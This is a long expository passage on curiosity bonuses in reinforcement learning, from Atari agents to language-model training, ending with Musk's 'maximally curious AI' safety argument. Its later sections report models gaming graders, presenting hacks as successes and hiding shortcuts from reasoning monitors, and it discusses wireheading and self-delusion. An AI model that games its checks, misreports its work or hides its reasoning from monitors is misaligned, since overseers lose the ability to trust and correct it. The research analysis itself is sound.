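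Researchers call rewards this rare "sparse." A network that learns from reward can't learn until it scores. Most agents of the time explored by usually taking the action they rated highest and occasionally a random one. That works if a few lucky moves can score, but not if scoring takes a long sequence of specific moves. An Atari agent has up to 18 actions. If only one sequence of ten actions led to the first point, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

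A curiosity bonus gives the network something to learn from in the meantime. The agent maximizes

$$r_t=r^e_t+\beta\,r^i_t,$$

where $r^e_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $r^i_t$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. Some experiments leave out the task reward to see what curiosity does alone.

### VIME: information gain in a neural network

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, stayed closest to the theory. Their agent has a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and action. An ordinary neural network stores one number for each connection between its units, called a weight. VIME's model stores a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a spread, and the curves together represent what the agent believes about how the world works. The agent earns a bonus when an observation shifts them:

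$$r'_t=r_t+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $q$ is the bell curves over them, and $\phi_t$ and $\phi_{t+1}$ are the curves' means and spreads before and after the observation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$. The divergence is the information gain that the 2013 knowledge-seeker maximizes, except that the hypotheses are settings of one neural network instead of all computable worlds. If an observation moves the mean of one weight by 0.1 and leaves its spread at 0.5, that weight contributes $0.1^2/(2\times0.5^2)=0.02$ natural units, or about 0.03 bits.

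Exact updating is impossible for a network of any useful size, so VIME approximates it by treating the weights as independent, estimating each shift in a single step, and retraining the model only at intervals. VIME also divides each gain by the typical gain of recent trials, which changes the agent's objective. For example, after the agent has tossed a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, the next toss yields only about 0.0007 bits on average, but if recent steps all yielded about that much, the division turns it into a bonus of about 1. The agent can therefore keep receiving a full bonus when it has almost nothing left to learn. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division does no harm because the gains stop varying once the model is fully trained. But tiny gains can still differ by large factors, so a random state could keep producing larger bonuses than a predictable one.

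In one simulated test, a car earned a reward only when it escaped a valley. In another, a running robot earned nothing until it had moved five units forward. Agents that explored through random noise in their controls almost never reached a goal, and a bonus for plain prediction error did little better. With VIME, the same learning algorithm reached the goal in most cases. A two-part swimming robot learned coordinated movement before it had found any reward. But if $\eta$ was too high, the agent put exploring ahead of the task.

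### Pseudo-counts: how new is this image?

An older kind of bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state. This bonus has good theoretical guarantees in small worlds, but in a video game the same screen seldom appears twice, so nearly every count is zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images so far, so that seeing one image also makes similar ones more probable. Let $\rho$ be an image's probability just before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ its probability just after. If the model were simply counting, the first would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and the second $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the total number of images. Solving for $\hat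 N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For an image that has appeared once in 100 frames, $\rho$ is 1/100 and $\rho'$ is 2/101, so the formula gives $\hat N=1$. The bonus, $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$, is 0.5 for a new image, about 0.05 after one visit and about 0.005 after a hundred.

Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to DQN, a game-playing network. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. By 100 million frames, the agent with the bonus had an average score of 3,439, higher than any previously published. A3C, a different learning algorithm, did little better than random play in 15 of 60 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

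The paper also proves a link to information gain. If $\mathrm{IG}$ is the gain from an image, measured in natural units, then

$$\mathrm{IG}\le \hat N^{-1}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{IG}\le \hat N^{-1/2}.$$

A bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ can therefore be large even where there is little to learn, though it is never small where there is much. At a pseudo-count of 100, $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is 0.1 while the information gain is at most 0.01. The information is also only about which images appear and how often, not about what the agent's actions do.

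Bellemare and colleagues regard the excess as an advantage. They argue that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain makes an agent explore too little, and in their tests a bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ did best after 200 million frames. Citing the 2013 knowledge-seeking paper, they add that planning for the sum of all future gains avoids this weakness. But only a universal agent can plan over the whole future in this way.

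### The curiosity module: ignoring what the agent cannot affect

The other common approach rewards the agent when its prediction of the next observation is wrong, much like Schmidhuber's earliest scheme. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that an agent that has to predict every pixel can stay curious forever about things that don't affect it. For example, it never loses interest in leaves moving in a breeze, because it can never predict where each leaf will be.

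Their solution, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts a summary of the image instead. One network condenses each image $s_t$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s_t)$. The module trains this network to guess, from the features of two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Leaves do not help with the guess, so the features have no reason to include them. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the bonus is its squared error:

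$$r^i_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D maze of nine rooms where the only reward is for finding a vest. When the agent started about 350 steps from the vest, it reached the vest in 66 percent of runs with the module. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted pixels ever succeeded. In another test, the agent started 270 steps away and white noise replaced 40 percent of the image. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score, while the one that predicted pixels did poorly.

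From the same distance without the noise, VIME averaged 46.1 percent and the module 100 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the VIME figure came from another group's work and the two bonuses ran with different learning algorithms. Still, it gave engineers little reason to prefer VIME's bonus, which was closer to true information gain.

Pathak and colleagues say that agents using visit counts are also drawn to noise. That is true of exact counts, since no two images of static are alike. Pseudo-counts may do better, because a density model can learn that all static is similar. Bellemare and colleagues used images of 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. With a simple model that treats each pixel of such images separately, the pseudo-count of a new image of static would reach 100 after about 1.2 million frames of static, so the agent would lose interest, but very slowly.

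### Curiosity without a task, and the noisy TV

In 2018 researchers from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh removed the task reward altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can give the task away. In many games an agent scores well just by staying alive. The bonus was

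$$r_t=-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\big),$$

the improbability of the next image's features given the current image $x_t$ and the action $a_t$. In practice they used squared error again. They compared several kinds of features, including Pathak's and those of a network with random weights that never trains.

With Pathak's features, the curious agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. One agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well because designers build games to lead players to new things. In Breakout, for instance, hitting bricks creates new patterns, and losing sends the agent back to a screen it has seen many times. In some games, such as Ice Hockey, seeking new things does not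 match scoring points, and a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

Burda and colleagues then tested the noisy television problem in a 3D maze with nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time with curiosity. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak's features and with random ones, though some agents learned to reach the goal after much longer training.

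Splitting the expected bonus into two parts shows why:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2=\underbrace{\|\hat\phi-\mathbb E\,\phi\|^2}_{\text{can shrink with learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}_{\text{noise}}$$

If the TV shows one of two pictures at random, with features 0 and 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5 and the agent earns 0.25 for every press of the button, however long it has been watching. The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent has the same fault, because its score also adds noise to information. Burda and colleagues write that even with a perfect model, their agents seek out the transitions with the highest entropy, a description that would fit the 2011 agent exactly.

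The neural version of the fault is worse in one respect, because it can occur even in a deterministic world. The 2011 agent is safe there because it can work out anything that follows from its information. Burda and colleagues point out that a network can fail to predict its world simply because it learns badly, is too small or cannot observe everything relevant; these limitations are all normal in real machines.

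The remote control also explains why Pathak's features did not help. They leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, but a change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button, so it is useful to include in the features. In Pathak's own test, the agent could not control the white noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the remote control as the case where this approach fails, and proposes estimating the noise. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020), which calls the fault the "couch-potato" issue, instead makes the features of neighbouring frames more similar so that random pictures average out.

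### Random network distillation

The Atari experiments in the large-scale study had shown no sign of the noisy-TV problem, but it appeared in an Atari game two months later, when several of the same researchers tested random network distillation (RND). For comparison, they trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through. The agent trained with the prediction bonus averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

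RND avoids this by asking a question whose answer is never random. A target network $f$ with random, fixed weights turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers. A predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to give the same output. The bonus is its error:

$$r^i=\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$$

A network makes smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image, even though the numbers being predicted have no meaning in themselves. With the two-picture TV, the predictor soon learns the right output for both pictures and the bonus disappears.

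In Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In Pitfall!, another game with sparse reward, RND never scored. Burda and colleagues also say RND cannot handle exploration that depends on long-range decisions, such as saving keys for the last two doors of the level in Montezuma's Revenge.

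RND's prediction target is not random, but noise can still produce novel images. A TV with endless different pictures would keep showing images on which the predictor has not trained. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built the Random Disco Maze to show this effect. Every piece of wall takes a new random colour at each step, so the agent almost never sees the same image twice. Agents with RND learned to avoid the walls, which end the episode, but did not explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares gave them enough novelty.

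### Agent57

Never Give Up, the agent in that paper, became the basis of the best-known result of the period. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Its bonus combines novelty within the current episode and novelty over the whole of training:

$$r^i_t=r^{\text{episodic}}_t\cdot\min\{\max\{\alpha_t,1\},5\},\qquad r^{\text{episodic}}_t\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}$$

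Here $n_t$ estimates how many similar states the agent has visited in this episode, and $\alpha_t$ is the RND error, scaled so that an average image gets 1. If the agent has been in similar states four times and $\alpha_t$ is 3, the bonus is $\tfrac12\times3=1.5$. The episodic part compares states using features like Pathak's, so random changes that the agent does not cause have little effect on it. In the Disco Maze, an agent with this bonus followed each branch to its end before turning back.

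Agent57 trains 32 versions of its behaviour, with the weight on curiosity, $\beta$, ranging from 0 to 0.3, and a controller chooses among them by their game scores. Curiosity is a training aid that the agent can drop when the task goes better without it. This matters because curiosity can conflict with the score. In a small test, an otherwise empty room of 15 by 15 squares has a coin that is worth 1 point and ends the episode. The best plan for the score is to walk straight to the coin, but the best plan for the most curious version is to avoid it and visit every other square.

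The agent passed the human benchmark in 51 games within five billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, which at the console's speed is about 41 years of continuous play. The scores in Montezuma's Revenge show how far the methods had come, although the amounts of training differ too much for a fair ranking of the bonuses:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,439 |
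| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no bonus | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for prediction error | 400 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

Later work reduced the training these methods needed and fixed some of their weaknesses. In the game Alien, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) addresses two problems with RND: it depends on how its random network is initialized, and its bonus fades over time. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the target's output random in a controlled way. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returned to pseudo-counts, though it acknowledges that counting is not the dominant approach in practice.

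### What the six papers were for

None of the six papers discusses wireheading or the safety of advanced AI in its main text. Pathak and colleagues use the word "safety" for the easy first level of Super Mario Bros., and the large-scale study uses "alignment" for the agreement between curiosity and game scores. A few passages do come close to the subject without naming it:

| Method | Stated purpose | Nearest approach to the safety question |
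|---|---|---|
| VIME | Exploration that works for machines with continuous movements | None |
| Pseudo-counts | Extending visit counts to worlds too large for counting | A list of games in which an agent can maximize the score without doing what the game asks |
| Curiosity module | Finding sparse rewards, exploring, and learning reusable skills | None |
| Large-scale study | Learning where nobody has designed a reward | A warning about agents that cause randomness themselves |
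| RND | A simple bonus that works with huge amounts of experience | A warning about agents that collect an early reward, die on purpose and start again |
| Agent57 | One agent that beats the human benchmark in every Atari game | None |

The engineers therefore knew well that agents exploit badly chosen rewards. They treated this as a performance problem and fixed it when it lowered performance.

Researchers also moved away from information gain because they wanted methods that worked at scale. The RND paper says that bonuses based on counts, information gain or improvement in prediction are hard to run across many copies of a game at once. RND needs only one pass through a network for each batch of images, and its results improved as the number of copies grew. These were good reasons to choose RND for someone trying to win at Montezuma's Revenge.

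### Would these agents use a delusion box?

No experiment in the six papers lets an agent rewrite its own observations, so we can only test the 2011 argument by reasoning from the formulas, which support part of it. If an agent sets the box to show the same picture forever, its predictions become perfect, its counts rise and its beliefs stop changing. The intrinsic reward then shrinks under all six methods. A curious network would therefore have a reason to switch the picture off, while the goal-seeking and prediction agents of 2011 would not.

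The task reward $r^e$ removes much of this protection, because an agent that maximizes $r^e+\beta r^i$ could fake $r^e$ and keep exploring. This objection applies to all the experiments except those without a task reward.

Even without a task reward, the agent could set the box to show something other than a constant picture. Unlike Ring and Orseau's ideal agent, a neural network cannot calculate in advance everything a known program will produce. If the box ran a program that generated random-looking pictures, a network rewarded for prediction error would keep mispredicting them, and RND would keep receiving images unlike those it had trained on. The agent would collect its bonus and learn nothing about the world outside the box. In the words of the large-scale study, such an agent "can reward itself without making any actual progress". Pathak's features would help little, because the agent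 controls the box as it does the TV.

VIME comes closest to keeping the original property, because it rewards a change in beliefs about how the world works. Once its model had learned that the pictures were random, further pictures would hardly move the bell curves. But the proof that a box cannot add information applies to an ideal reasoner with exact beliefs. VIME measures how far an approximate update moves an approximate model, and this movement is not guaranteed to reflect learning. VIME also divides the reward by recent gains, which makes it a still less reliable measure of learning.

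Agent57's designers deliberately departed from information gain. The agent empties its episodic memory at the start of every episode, so familiar rooms count as new again, because it may need to pass through old rooms many times to reach new ones. A knowledge-seeking agent that erased its own memory this way would be wireheading, but here the designers chose the erasure. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, describes other agents that exploit a novelty bonus by going back and forth between new and familiar states. It also describes a later method, NovelD, that stops this by rewarding only the first visit to a state in each episode.

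The bonus is also a number that the software computes. These networks learn to repeat whatever led to a high number, and none of the formulas distinguishes a bonus earned by exploring from one produced by tampering with the program. An Atari agent cannot reach that program, but a more capable agent with access to it would have the same incentive to tamper as AIXI with its wire.

These agents would not have been harmless even if they had been free from self-delusion. In Super Mario Bros., Pathak's agent learned to kill enemies without any reward for it, probably because killing them let it reach new parts of the level. Agents trained with RND tended to seek danger once they had collected the rewards they knew how to get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates, possibly because such situations are hard to reach and so remained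 rare in their experience.

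## 2024 to 2026: curiosity bonuses and reward gaming in language models

Sparse reward became a problem again when engineers began to train language models by reinforcement learning. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict a huge body of existing text, and reinforcement learning then changes what it tends to write. Engineers brought back the curiosity bonuses of the Atari years for this second stage. Meanwhile, the models learned to exploit flaws in the tests used to grade them, which at least resembles the behavior Ring and Orseau had predicted for reward maximizers.

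### Models that settle too early

For mathematics and programming, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that passed more probable. A common version, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

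Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, and the four right ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. Each right answer then gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training shifts probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that easy questions are a problem too, because the model learns very little from a group of nearly identical right answers.

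The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the reward as sparse because the checker scores only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. A language model has a large advantage over a network learning to play Atari games, since it has already been trained on a lot of mathematics and often gets some answers right at the start. But it then finds a few kinds of answer that work and stops trying others. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because the entropy of the model's choice of next token drops sharply early in training.

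One sign of the narrowing appears when models get many attempts at each problem. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites a comparison in which models without this training eventually solved more problems than the trained versions. It also cites work in which longer training widened the range of problems models could solve, so the narrowing may not be inevitable.

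### CDE: paying for unlikely answers

At Tencent, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They converted each written solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the visits to each cell. Most solutions landed in the same few cells, so the counts could hardly tell a new line of reasoning from an old one. They then turned to signals from the model itself. The first is the average improbability of its own answer:

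$$B(q,o)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave each token before writing it. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of about 0.11, while one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 gets about 0.69.

This is nearly the Shannon agent's score, with one large difference. The Shannon agent was after improbable observations, and the world supplied those. Here the model supplies the improbable thing itself, and it can always do so by writing nonsense. Dai and colleagues saw the danger and called it reward hacking. They therefore cap the bonus:

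$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\min\Big\{\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\Big\}$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and the weight $\omega_t$ shrinks during training. If $\kappa$ is 3 and $\omega_t$ is 1, the bonus can raise a right answer's reward from 1 to at most 1.33 and a wrong answer's from −1 to at most −0.67. A wrong answer can therefore never score higher than a right one by being unusual. Mistakes the model was confident about get the lowest reward because they receive almost no bonus.

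Dai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. With GRPO, the bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. It added 2.5 points on both the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school competition. Each edition has 30 problems, so the model solved less than one additional problem per attempt. The gain was larger when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, with the share of 2024 problems it solved at least once rising from 41.9 to 48.5 percent.

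The average improved only when the bonus was later removed. With a constant weight, it stayed at 48.2, the same as without the curiosity bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then cut it abruptly.

The second signal is closer to information gain. Some training methods include a critic, a network that predicts how much reward an answer will receive. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and added a bonus where the outputs disagreed. Predictors disagree when they lack data, but after enough tosses of a fair coin they all predict the same average, so known randomness should stop producing a bonus. The disagreement did fall steadily during training. The average score was 46.5 percent with the standard method, 46.6 with two outputs, and 48.6 with 16.

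However, the critic predicts reward, so the bonus encourages the model to explore which answers the grader will accept, including any wrong answers the grader accepts by mistake.

### ExpDis: a separate model that explores

Punjwani and Goldblum revived random network distillation, the bonus that had worked in Montezuma's Revenge. Their networks measure how unfamiliar an answer is from the language model's internal activity while it processes the text. The reward for an answer $\tau$ is

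$$R(\tau)=\begin{cases}1+\lambda N(\tau)-P(\tau)&\text{if the answer is right}\\-1-P(\tau)&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $N$ is the answer's novelty, $\lambda$ is the weight on novelty, and $P$ is a penalty for overly long answers. The bonus applies only to correct answers.

They needed that restriction because rewarding novelty everywhere made training unstable. The model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage." With $\lambda$ at 0.5, for example, a wrong answer with a novelty of 5 would receive a reward of 1.5, while a right but familiar answer would receive about 1. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the model produces the noise. It is also the closest this literature comes to testing the delusion box on a curious network, because the model writes the text that determines its bonus. The result counts against the bonus, because the model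 could collect it without learning anything.

The bonus still caused problems when restricted to right answers. When Punjwani and Goldblum added this version directly to DAPO, the strongest standard method they tried, the model was slightly less accurate in mathematics than with DAPO alone. It also did worse on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions than it had before any of this training. They attribute this decline to the checker testing only mathematics, which means a model could forget most of what it learned from Wikipedia and still earn full reward.

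Their remedy, ExpDis, gives exploration to a second copy of the model:

1. The explorer trains for 200 updates with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter discards wrong answers, overlong ones and ones that loop, then keeps the shortest surviving solution to each problem, up to 500 in all.
3. The student, which never receives a novelty bonus, learns to imitate those solutions and then trains for 100 updates on correctness alone.

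The whole procedure can also run in several rounds within the same budget, each starting from the latest student. On three small models, ExpDis scored higher on average than DAPO across five mathematics benchmarks, even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Replacing random network distillation with other novelty measures lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

The design partly resembles BoMAI, in which a human mentor explores so that the agent doesn't have to. But Punjwani and Goldblum aim to improve mathematical performance. When they write that the separation makes exploration "safe to scale aggressively," they mean that the student keeps its abilities as exploration increases.

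### What the other methods are for

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists fourteen earlier works on exploration for language models, so these two are part of an active field. Hu and colleagues' method rewards correct answers that differ from one another and restarts the model from promising partial solutions. On Qwen3-1.7B, its solve rate was about 5 percentage points higher than GRPO's on the first attempt and about 7 points higher within 16 attempts.

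Curiosity bonuses have also been used in training without an automatic checker. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds one to training based on people's judgements of a model's answers. Such training makes answers better liked but less varied, and the bonus is meant to restore variety at comparable "alignment quality," which here means how well the answers fit human preferences, not how safe the model is. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) gives one bonus to answers whose internal representation differs from the rest of the batch, and another for "usefulness," which draws on Schmidhuber's later theory that learning is a form of compression. Each bonus has a weight of only 0.1 in the reward.

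These methods are meant to improve accuracy or variety. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Punjwani and Goldblum claim that curiosity makes a model more honest or less dangerous. They warn that the bonus itself can lead to strange bad answers or lost abilities.

The theorists' agents also appear in research from this period. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines the count-based bonus of Bellemare and colleagues and the Shannon and Square rewards as Aslanides defined them. In one example, the Shannon and Square rewards both favor keeping a random display switched on, the same fault that led to the 2013 redesign.

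### How models game their graders

AI companies now use "reward hacking" to mean scoring well without doing the task that the score was supposed to measure. A model asked for a sorting program might exploit a flawed test by writing a program that only returns the expected answers, while the grader still works as designed. A model that edits the test file goes further because it changes what the grader measures. Overwriting the score itself would be wireheading in the full sense. Most of the published evidence is about models exploiting flawed tests.

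Anthropic was already testing for reward hacking in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a system card being the safety document that accompanies a release. Later figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The tests set tasks that have no honest solution and record how often the model cheats:

| Test | Model | No warning against hacking | With a warning |
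|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less than the older one, and a warning reduced its cheating more. On screen tasks, the older model cheated more often after the warning. Because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, we can infer little from these rates about how the models behave in ordinary work.

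*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. It analyzes 681 runs that two automated judges both classed as reward hacking. In 291 of them (42.7 percent), the agent identified the shortcut in its write-up and presented it as a successful strategy. Another language model classified the write-ups, so the exact share depends on its judgment. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced hacking by 24.4 percentage points in GPT-5.4 but by only 7.8 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a drop that could be due to chance.

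*why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, gives some reason to doubt that these models plan how to reach the reward, as AIXI would. When the model misreported its work, its written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. Across many models, cheating on tasks correlated with inventing plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that does not exist. A habit of producing something that looks acceptable would explain both without long-range planning for reward.

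Training could easily instil such a habit. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found models reaching correct answers on science benchmarks by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. It conjectures that rewarding only the final answer makes guessing rational, because a guess may be rewarded, while giving up is not. The paper did not test that explanation with a training experiment.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more direct experiment, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed training tasks they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated in dozens of situations, including a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Yet, like the normal model, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto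 the internet. These refusals broke down when the prompt said the model would be graded and a grader was in plain view. So learning to cheat did not make the model harmful in most situations, only when a harmful act looked like the way to a good grade.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried in rare cases to game its grading during training, though it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. In one run the paper describes, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly dropped by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

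A penalty on the written reasoning could teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Engineers who relied on that reasoning to monitor the model would then miss the shortcuts.

These cases support the weaker half of Ring and Orseau's diagnosis, that optimizing a measured score will produce behavior that raises the score and neglects the task. None of them shows a model taking control of the reward signal its training algorithm receives, so the prediction that a more capable model would do so remains unconfirmed.

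### Would a curiosity bonus help?

The obvious experiment is to train two copies of a model on tasks with known loopholes, one with a curiosity bonus and one without, and count how often each uses the loopholes. None of the works cited here reports such an experiment. Punjwani and Goldblum come closest, because they measured whether a model's reasoning supports its final answer. The novelty bonus usually lowered this score, though only mildly by the last round. That is a change for the worse, although unsupported answers are not the same as cheating.

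One argument is that curiosity would reduce gaming because a trick becomes familiar with use, so its bonus shrinks and the model becomes more likely to try other answers. Dai and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that their bonuses discourage early exploitation of "spurious high-reward trajectories." With the bonuses, accuracy rose more slowly at first and ended higher. This is consistent with their suggestion, but the evidence does not include a count of spurious answers.

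The cap on their bonus also means that a trick that reliably fools the checker can earn much more reward than honest work. With the earlier values of $\kappa=3$ and $\omega_t=1$, honest work that succeeds 60 percent of the time and always earns the full bonus has an average reward of about 0.53. A trick that always fools the checker earns 1 even without a bonus.

The case that curiosity would increase gaming looks stronger. These bonuses are meant to help a model find rare ways to get reward, and a loophole is one. A 300-update run in the ExpDis experiments uses 19,200 answers. If one answer in 100,000 would exploit a particular loophole, the run has about a 17 percent chance of finding it. A bonus that made such answers three times as common would raise the chance to about 44 percent, and ordinary training would then reinforce use of the loophole.

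ExpDis could unintentionally make reward gaming worse. Its novelty bonus goes to answers that the checker accepts, so an unfamiliar answer that the checker wrongly accepts earns the full bonus. The filter relies on the same verdict and then keeps the shortest solution to each problem, which will often be the one that skipped the work.

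## 2023 to 2026: the claim that a maximally curious AI would be safe

In 2023, Elon Musk claimed that curiosity would make an AI safe for people, and he offered this as the safety plan of his new company, xAI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built curious controllers in 1991, had made a similar prediction in interviews. The engineers who added curiosity bonuses to language models had a different aim, which was to get more right answers. Ring and Orseau's 2011 argument was about self-delusion rather than harm to people, so the safety claim needs a separate argument.

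### Musk's argument

In April 2023, Elon Musk said he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the nature of the universe, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI*. That July, he presented xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. TechCentral reported that he thought a "maximally curious" AI would favor people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity."

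In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Musk's reasons for not programming morality into an AI directly. One reason is that someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Musk also worried that a machine with a precise idea of good behavior would need only a small change to do the exact opposite, which online writers call the Waluigi effect. Alexander sees little evidence for the effect. He adds that if it were real, a curious AI could also flip and prefer moon dust to cities.

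Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2026, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He started from xAI's mission of understanding the universe. "You have to be curious and you have to exist" to do that, he said, so the AI would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also have to be strict about truth, because it could not understand anything while deluded. Musk argued that an AI curious about everything would want to see how humanity develops. Killing everyone would add only a tiny number of nearly identical robots, relative to those that already existed, and would lose the information associated with humanity.

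Musk described all this as only probable. He also told Patel that people will not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so their safety would depend on its values.

Musk has repeated the argument since. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), from July, he said that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity", though he still saw some risk. In an October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he compared people's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, where the keepers mark the boundary and otherwise leave them alone, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the conversation. He also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us", according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

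The step about delusion is close to Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box. Musk also draws on *2001: A Space Odyssey* to argue that nobody should make an AI lie. The ship's computer, HAL, has orders to bring the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, so it decides to deliver them dead. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that HAL did what its orders asked for instead of what the people giving them wanted. A perfectly honest machine could make the same mistake.

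### Schmidhuber's version

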